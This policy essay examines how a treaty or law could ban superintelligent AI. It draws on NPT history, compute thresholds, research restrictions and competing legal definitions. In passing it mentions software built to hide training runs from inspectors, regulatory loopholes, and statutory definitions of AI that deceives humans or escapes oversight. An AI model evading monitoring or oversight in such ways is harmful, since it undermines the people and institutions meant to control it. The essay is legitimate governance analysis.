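In 1968 William Foster said that "manufacture" included building a prototype or making components useful only in a nuclear explosive device. He also treated evidence of a weapons purpose as a sign of a violation. The table applies these tests to AI, with superintelligence replacing the nuclear explosive device and monitoring of chips and laboratories replacing nuclear safeguards. The last column gives the position under the 2025 draft treaty. Interpretability research studies how models work internally, and alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

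| Activity | Purpose | Prototype | Single-use component | Monitoring | Scher and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large training run | Clear only if plans mention superintelligence | Possibly | No | Can measure the computing used | Forbidden above the limit, with possible exceptions |
| Small experiments on training algorithms | Rarely clear | No | No | Very difficult, since a few chips are enough | Restricted if the gain would be significant |
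| AI agents improving AI | Often clear | Possibly | No | Possible in declared data centres | Restricted if they do restricted research |
| Designing AI chips | Unclear, since chips have many uses | No | No | Feasible, since few companies make the chips | Restricted if the chips are better |
| Capability testing | Usually safety, but results also guide developers | No | No | Can show who uses the results | Not on the restricted list |
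| Interpretability and alignment research | Usually safety | No | No | Can show whether it also raises capabilities | Lawful unless it advances general capabilities |
| Running existing models | Depends on the task | Usually not | No | Possible, but difficult for research tasks | Allowed, with monitoring of large clusters |
| Stockpiling chips | Suspicious if far beyond declared needs | No | No | Easy for large data centres | Allowed in declared facilities |

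### Components and prototypes

The rule on single-use components is the firmest part of Foster's statement, but it does not help with any of the eight activities, because chips, data, training code and skilled engineers have ordinary commercial uses. An inspector can often recognise an unusual bomb part, but a training algorithm for a chatbot may be identical to one for a superintelligence. The closest AI equivalent of a single-use component is probably software written to hide a training run from inspectors. Banning such software would restrict little honest work, since it has no legitimate use under the treaty, but it would also do little to stop a developer who had no need to hide.

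The idea of a prototype transfers to AI a little better. A model that nearly met the definition of superintelligence, and that its developer built to learn how to make one that fully met it, would be a prototype in the ordinary sense. But each generation of models is a step towards the next, and if every such step counted as a prototype, every general-purpose model on the market would be illegal. If only a near-superintelligence counted, the developer might not know it had made one until training ended. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by their abilities than by FLOP, but they write that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before training it.

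A state gains nothing from a bomb until it is nearly complete, because an unfinished one cannot explode and has no other use. AI systems built on the way to superintelligence can make money, help treat patients and write software, and they may also help their developer build better models. Governments would therefore have strong commercial reasons to let the work continue even as it became dangerous. Inspectors would also have no final assembly to watch for.

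### A purpose that companies announce

Evidence of purpose was the hardest thing to find in the nuclear cases, but in AI it is often public. Scher and colleagues note that many companies openly say they want to build AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. Under Foster's test, such statements would count as evidence against those companies.

Applied literally, this would prohibit almost everything such a company does, from renting computers to cleaning data, but allow an identical project whose owner had described it more modestly. Companies would also change their language as soon as a ban counted it against them. The word is already losing its value as evidence. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that the US government has officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence", so an American company could now use the term for any AI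 product.

A purpose test works better when the evidence concerns a particular project. An internal plan, with a date and a budget, to train a model that would take over the company's research would be stronger evidence of purpose than a slogan. Even then, the test would miss a developer who created a superintelligence while trying to build something else. A treaty would need another rule for that case, such as the draft's training limits, which apply whatever the developer intended.

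### AI agents that do the research

The draft's distinction between training a new model and running an old one matters because it lets people keep using existing AI. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models would not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. They warned that once AI could automate a substantial part of its own development, governments would have to control the running of models too, by more invasive means.

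That condition is much closer to being met in late 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. A treaty could forbid research agents to run any experiment it forbids human researchers to run. But an agent is far easier to copy than a scientist, and inspectors would have to examine what it was working on, since the computer running it might look the same as one answering customers' questions.

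An inspector with good access might still be unsure whether a company had broken the rules. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. Much of the evidence redacted from the assessment had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers remained significantly uncertain about it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. An international inspectorate would also have difficulty publishing its evidence, because a full account of how a company broke the rules might teach others to do the same.

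### Where monitoring works

Foster's list of permitted activities applies to AI better than the rest of his statement. He accepted stockpiles of fissionable material for a peaceful programme under safeguards, and a treaty could allow large stocks of AI chips on similar terms. The draft requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. It also lets the Executive Council limit yearly chip production so that no state can build up a large surplus.

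Monitoring is far less useful for small experiments. According to Scher, an earlier study of two leading models found that around half of the algorithmic innovations used in them had taken fewer than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total, to develop. A person could own twice that many chips without declaring them, and would need approval only at ten times that much computing. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small in the world.

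Research on equipment of this scale can contribute to much larger models. In one public contest, entrants try to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. One method from the contest, an algorithm called Muon for adjusting a model during training, was later used in much larger commercial models. By April 2026, AI agents had made some of the contributions. An inspector who judged one of these entries only by its purpose would call it a hobby project, and would probably be right.

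Small experiments have limits, though, because many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, and others show their full value only at scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the second case with invented figures, in which one technique makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large runs four times as efficient. Researchers without large computers would overlook some of the best ideas. A limit on large training runs would therefore slow research somewhat even if the treaty did not mention research.

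### Whether a limit on training runs could hold by itself

If a ban on large training runs were enough, governments could leave research alone and avoid most of these difficulties. The main argument against relying on such a ban is that algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three similar estimates, ranging from a halving every eight months to a fourfold reduction each year.

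If the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year, it falls a hundredfold in a little over four years. A model that today requires a run at the prohibited limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would then require only 10²², which 16 H100s can complete in about a week. Nobody would have to approve that run or know about it. This assumes research would continue at its present pace, which is unlikely if nobody could test ideas at full scale, but a slower pace would only postpone the problem.

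OpenAI's recently published figures for the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 suggest that progress can also be much less steady. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 of these models for METR. They fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

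This does not mean that algorithms are improving seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a developer uses more computing or better data. A FLOP limit would stop at least the gains from larger runs. The data come from one company and measure predictions of its own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that the bend in the curve is a measurement artefact but accepts that it could be, since OpenAI used little test data.

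In *gw's Shortform*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), offers a less dramatic explanation. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing capacity it already had. This is plausible, and it would make the sudden acceleration partly a one-time event.

Even on that explanation, the METR finding is evidence against relying on a training limit alone. A limit in force in early 2026 might have blocked the larger runs, but developers would still have had the two years of research and could have applied it to every model below the limit. Governments watching only the size of training runs would have had little warning. If AI agents caused some of the acceleration, as OpenAI expects them to in future, the limit would have to fall even faster. The draft's technical body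 could lower it, but each reduction would bring more small clusters under the rules, and those are the hardest to find.

A limit on pretraining alone would be weaker still, because developers can improve a model afterwards. They do this mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. He attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* is more cautious about the cause, because developers began using more computing to run their models at around the same time. The draft partly covers these later improvements by counting reinforcement learning as training and setting a separate limit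 of 10²³ FLOP for training after the first stage, but it does not limit how much computing a user spends on running a model.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. According to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each company would stop at a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue. Unlike a FLOP limit, a loss limit would account for better algorithms. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz adds that companies prepare their text differently, so their scores are hard to compare. Loss and FLOP limits would work better together than alone, but neither would stop a researcher from finding a better method and saving it for later.

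### Scientific freedom

The most obvious objection to a research ban is that it would punish people for ideas. The draft forbids states to support prohibited research by teaching or publishing it, which could affect a university lecture or a blog post. In 1966, Alva Myrdal raised a similar objection to a ban on early nuclear research. The problem is worse in AI because much of the research is mathematics and code, and far more people can do it. The United States has never settled whether its secrecy rules for privately discovered nuclear information are constitutional. A court might have decided the question in 1979, when a magazine wanted to publish an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case.

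Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that without a research ban, better algorithms would eventually make ordinary home computers dangerous. Governments would then have to monitor those computers or give up, so a narrow restriction now might prevent a much more intrusive one later. This argument is strong if one accepts that superintelligence could destroy humanity and that algorithms will keep improving, but much weaker if one doubts either point, because the loss of freedom would be certain and immediate.

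Critics could also object that a state might use the monitoring of researchers against its political opponents. The authors answer that a race to superintelligence could concentrate far more power in the winner's hands. That may be true, but it does not protect a particular scientist from a government that abuses the treaty. Their suggestions of narrow powers, transparency and shared control address that risk more directly. Independent courts with the power to review a refusal or a prosecution would also help.

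### Safety research

A research ban might also stop the work that could make advanced AI safe. Kaplan describes reinforcement learning as a way to teach a model to write code and solve scientific problems, and also to be honest and harmless, so a better method for one purpose may well serve the other. Capability tests that show whether a model is dangerous also show its developer which abilities still need work.

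The draft would let researchers keep studying existing models and continue controlled research under supervision. The technical body could also allow larger training runs for safety evaluations and other activities it considers safe. But the exceptions mention evaluations and not alignment, and the United States or China could veto any of them. An alignment researcher with a new training method would have to persuade officials that the method would not also make general-purpose models significantly better, which may be impossible to know in advance.

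A deeper disagreement is about which models safety researchers need. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very advanced systems, when people might no longer be able to recover from a failure. If they are right, a critic of the ban could object, researchers who never see such systems may spend decades on the wrong problems. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody should create those systems merely to study them if the first serious mistake could be impossible to recover from. They also reject letting early human-level AI do the alignment research, because it might be misaligned or might not be able to solve the problem in time.

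Their answer is persuasive about building a superintelligence for study, but less so about models only slightly more capable than today's, which might reveal new problems at much lower risk. To allow those models, officials would have to decide how large a step is safe for each new model, without being able to predict reliably what it could do.

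## How precisely an AI prohibition must be worded

Anyone who wants to ban superintelligence but cannot define it might draw an argument from the NPT's long survival:

1. The NPT has lasted although it leaves its object and its main forbidden act undefined.
2. It could do so because everyone recognised a bomb, because inspectors could follow a measurable material, and because few states tested the limits of the wording.
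3. A ban on superintelligence would have the same advantages.
4. The ban can therefore leave its object undefined too.

### Why the NPT managed without definitions

The NPT has lasted, and Sweden, Japan and West Germany, which all worried Soviet officials in 1966, never built a bomb. Vague wording may have helped, since governments that read "manufacture" differently could all sign the same text, but alliances, the cost of a bomb and foreign pressure probably mattered more. Enforcement has also depended less on the undefined words than one might expect. In Iran's case, the IAEA's Board relied on the safeguards agreement, and the Security Council relied on its power to respond to threats to peace. An AI ban that left its terms undefined would need a similar agreement or power to rely on.

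Governments could easily recognise a bomb when they signed the treaty, because nuclear weapons had existed for 23 years. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so any definition of one relies on prediction. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns for a ban, thinks the original idea was clear enough. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate transcript, he says that early writers such as Alan Turing meant machines that could do everything far better than people. Most people would probably recognise such a machine, but perhaps only after it was too late to ban it.

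The word "superintelligence" is losing its meaning. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* describes technology companies using it as a marketing term. The US government has also renamed all AI "Super Intelligence". The British government told Parliament in November 2025 that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" around the concept (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)).

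The comparison between AI chips and fissile material is the strongest. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty relies on counting chips, argue that verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and leading developers need thousands of them. But physics largely fixes how much fissile material a bomb needs, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given level of AI ability. Inspectors could track the chips and still not know what a given number of them can do.

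AI companies would test the limits of a ban more often than states tested those of the NPT. Few states came close to the limit of "manufacture", because a half-built bomb is of no use, but AI companies have commercial reasons to work near any plausible limit all the time. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI used in research. Since only a few companies can train the largest models, a treaty body could plausibly apply vague wording to those training runs by judging each company individually, but it could not do this for the small experiments that anyone with a few chips can run.

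### When it pays to define in advance

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow treats the choice between precise and general laws as a question of when the law's content is decided. A speed limit is a rule, so drivers know what is forbidden before they set out. A ban on driving at an "excessive" speed is a standard, so a judge decides afterwards what was forbidden. Rules take more work to write, because lawmakers have to study the problem first, but they are easier to use. Under a standard, every driver has to guess what a judge would decide, and every judge has to work out the answer. Rules are therefore worth the extra work when the same kind of conduct happens often, while standards are better when cases are rare and varied.

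On this analysis, the NPT's drafters made a defensible choice in leaving "manufacture" undefined, because governments have argued seriously about the term in only a handful of cases, and those cases differed greatly. AI developers, by contrast, start experiments and training runs every day and need to know beforehand whether they are lawful, which favours rules. Standards suit rare events, but only when a judgment after the event can still do some good. Creating a superintelligence would be a rare event, but the people who want a ban fear that nobody could reverse it.

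Domestic standards also become more precise with use, because the first rulings guide later ones. No court or other international body has given such a ruling on "manufacture". *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott et al., 2000) explains why this problem is common between states. It compares international agreements by how binding they are, how precise they are, and how far they let courts or other bodies interpret them. Where such bodies are weak, states themselves interpret the vague terms meant to restrain them.

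Vague wording favours states that can act on their own reading of it. Iran could deny for twenty years that it had violated Article II, because nobody had the authority to rule on the question. The United States could announce a violation and impose penalties without having to persuade a judge. A weak state can also deny a violation, but it cannot impose penalties and may still suffer them. Under an AI treaty, the United States and China would be the states most able to act on their own reading, and they would also have the most advanced developers, so both would be tempted to read a vague ban loosely. Article II does not bind the permanent members of the Security Council, so they have no such temptation when they interpret it.

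An AI ban would also have to apply to companies and individual researchers, whereas Article II binds only governments. Each country would have to write the ban into its criminal law, where vague wording is much less acceptable. American courts can strike down a criminal statute if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, so wording that diplomats could accept for decades might still fail in court.

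### The statement of October 2025

The best-known call for a ban, the Statement on Superintelligence, is a single sentence. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded, released it on 22 October 2025 and later counted almost 65,000 signatures. The signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who have little else in common politically. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which should stay in place until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it.

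The sentence defines none of these terms, but a paragraph above it describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Zvi Mowshowitz reprints both texts in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* and explains why he signed. It is therefore a little unfair to complain that superintelligence is completely undefined, though "significantly" and "essentially" leave a lot of room for interpretation. The conditions for lifting the ban are even vaguer. Nobody knows how many scientists make a broad consensus, but the ban would stay in place until somebody showed that one existed, so the doubt would favour keeping it.

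Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, made the fullest objection. In the debate that Shapira hosted, he called the concept of superintelligence "quite nebulous" and said that a ban would require a legal definition. He expected any definition to cover AI that people would want, such as a system that had largely solved mathematics, sped up several sciences, and surpassed every human at coding and legal reasoning. He thought such a system would probably exist by about 2030 without threatening anybody, and he saw no reason not to call it superintelligent. He said that he and his colleagues had avoided the word in the Action Plan partly because they could not be sure they all meant the same thing by it.

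Ball also objected to the safety condition, arguing that researchers would have to build at least large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it was safe. A ban would therefore in practice leave the work to one officially approved group, a monopoly he considered dangerous in itself. According to Mowshowitz, Ball said he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence.

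The statement's defenders gave three different replies. In one, the writer Scott Alexander argued that people can usefully declare what they want before anyone has a plan for achieving it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed the statement, agreed that it was not a detailed policy proposal and that much work remained. This reply works for a campaign statement, and the history of the NPT supports it. The Irish Resolution of 1961 called for a treaty in general terms, and negotiators then spent years on the wording. The resolution is a precedent for a vague appeal, but it doesn't show that the ban itself can be equally vague.

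Tegmark compared the statement with the campaign against child labour, whose supporters did not first define "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour is far easier to regulate. The child labour laws that followed did contain definitions. Britain's Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills, and factory inspectors could not have enforced it without an age. The comparison therefore supports campaigning without definitions and then writing a precise law.

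In the debate Tegmark went further, saying that the law would not need to define superintelligence at all. Companies would have to convince independent experts that a powerful system would not, for example, help terrorists make biological weapons or overthrow the government. He argued that drug regulators already work this way, asking for evidence about every side effect instead of banning named ones. Ball replied that a regulator can test aircraft parts against technical standards, but that nobody knows the equivalent for a system that can do almost anything. He also expected industries that feared competition to push for rules against job losses.

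Tegmark's proposal is the most practical of the three replies, because it puts the burden of proof on the company and does not depend on a disputed word. But somebody still has to define which systems need approval, and Tegmark's own test, whether "plausible experts think" a system could cause harm, is very loose. His nuclear reactor example supports setting a precise threshold instead. As he described the law, a company must show that it expects less than one meltdown in 10,000 years, a number that regulators chose in advance.

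The argument between Ball and Tegmark was mostly about one word, but a treaty would need wording for the final object, the forbidden activities, and the trigger for inspections. A mistake would have different consequences in each of the three.

### The final object

Legislators have tried several times to define superintelligence since September 2025. In the United States, Senator Josh Hawley introduced S. 2938 a few weeks before the statement, and Sanders and Casar introduced their bill a year later. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in September 2026 that the campaign group ControlAI had drafted (Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). Sobel also argued for a separate amendment with a different definition, which could be the first legal definition of superintelligence if Parliament passes the amendment, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch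 Amendment*.

| Text | What counts as superintelligence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley's bill, 2025 | AI with, among other traits, long-term autonomy and superhuman cognitive performance | Mostly comparison with people |
| October 2025 statement | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Comparison with people |
| Scher and colleagues' draft, 2025 | AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | Power to do harm |
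| Sobel's bill, 2026 | AI that can seriously damage British security by overcoming or evading the authorities | Power to do harm |
| Kill switch amendment | AI that can compromise national security, escape oversight and upend international stability | Power to do harm |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, 2026 | AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | Either |

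Definitions that compare AI with people are sensitive to small changes in wording. A model of late 2026 might "match" people across a broad range of tasks and still fall far short of outperforming everyone at essentially everything. A developer could also easily escape the stricter test by leaving its system poor at a few tasks. The definitions based on power avoid this problem and apply whatever a company or government calls the product. But nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat a government. Sobel's definition might also cover a program that is good only at hacking, if it could evade the intelligence services and do serious damage.

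These bills may not become law soon. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the British government will not back Sobel's bill, though it is considering narrower measures. But the bills do show that an exact definition of superintelligence is hard to get right. A vague definition would matter less in a treaty whose other rules were precise, because inspectors and courts would rarely have to apply it. It would mainly explain the purpose of the other rules. If the treaty banned only superintelligence itself, every developer could say that its next model was not yet a superintelligence, and other governments could disprove this only by waiting.

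### The forbidden activities

This is where the NPT is vaguest and governments have argued most. Sanders and Casar tried to be more specific by adding a ban on "precursor" characteristics. According to Reason, the text would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows any one of six listed traits. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), are the capacity to deceive humans, modify its own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

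This list is less precise than it looks. Its entries are so broad that Reason, a libertarian magazine, concludes that the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies have already built. The sponsors said in their press release that current models can automate research and hack into computers, which supports this reading. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI. It would leave many specialised systems alone, but it would probably pause the best general-purpose models. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. The existing bill uses that term once and does not define it.

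ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* forbids the pursuit of "automated AI research and development" and lists what this includes, such as choosing hypotheses, designing training methods and running whole research projects. The ban applies only if the AI acts with "material autonomy", which it lacks if a person has approved the work before each important stage. A company could therefore try to stay within the law by having an employee approve every stage without reading much. The draft closes this gap for dangerous skills by disregarding human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but it does not repeat those words for research. A court might apply the same rule to research anyway, but a developer could reasonably argue that it should not.

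The same draft also shows the problem with vague wording. Under it, acting with "reckless disregard" of the risk of developing superintelligence is a crime punishable by up to life imprisonment. The draft presumes a substantial risk whenever someone's work materially improves an AI's skill at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money or developing dangerous technology. An improvement is material if an expert would consider it "meaningful". Almost any better general-purpose model could meet that test, because a model that gets better at writing software usually also gets better at finding weaknesses in it. Prosecutors would then have to choose which companies to charge, and companies could not know in advance whether they would be charged.

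The draft limits this uncertainty by requiring a minister to prescribe the precautions that developers must take, explain to Parliament which threat each precaution addresses, and review the explanation at least every six months. This is better than leaving everything to the courts. A treaty could similarly combine a general ban with a detailed list that a technical body updates, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The general ban would cover methods that nobody has invented yet, which an exact list would miss.

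### The trigger for inspection

A trigger for closer inspection can be far more exact than a definition of superintelligence, because it does not have to identify one. According to CongressDocket, Hawley's bill defines an "advanced" system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and defines superintelligence separately. Systems above that threshold go to the Department of Energy for testing. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* puts the fines for non-compliance at a minimum of one million dollars a day.

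If the number that triggers an inspection is too low, harmless developers are inspected, which is much less serious than being wrongly convicted. If it is too high, inspectors miss what they are looking for. Drafters can therefore set it low. Scher and colleagues set their threshold for approval and monitoring at 10²² FLOP and their outright ban at 10²⁴, and they chose cautiously because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous. A mistake about the ban does more harm than a mistake about the trigger. They estimate that two openly available models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took only four to five times as much computing as the ban allows. A limit so close to ordinary products is easier to defend as grounds for inspection than for prosecution.

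A vague trigger would repeat one of the NPT's most serious problems. The IAEA's authority to investigate weapons work that involves no nuclear material is doubtful, so a state can dispute the inspectors' right to ask questions before anyone has looked at the evidence. With a numerical threshold, the dispute would be about a measurement. The main weakness of a threshold is that a developer can stay just below it or split a project into parts. ControlAI's draft partly addresses this by requiring anyone who supplies computing power, in addition to following the regular reporting rules, to report any customer they suspect of breaking the ban, whatever the amount of computing power involved.

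The number would also become outdated as algorithms improve, so the treaty would have to specify who may change it. Hawley's bill lets the energy secretary propose a different definition of an advanced system but requires Congress to approve it. That protects developers from a sudden change, but researchers may make the old number useless before a legislature agrees on a new one.
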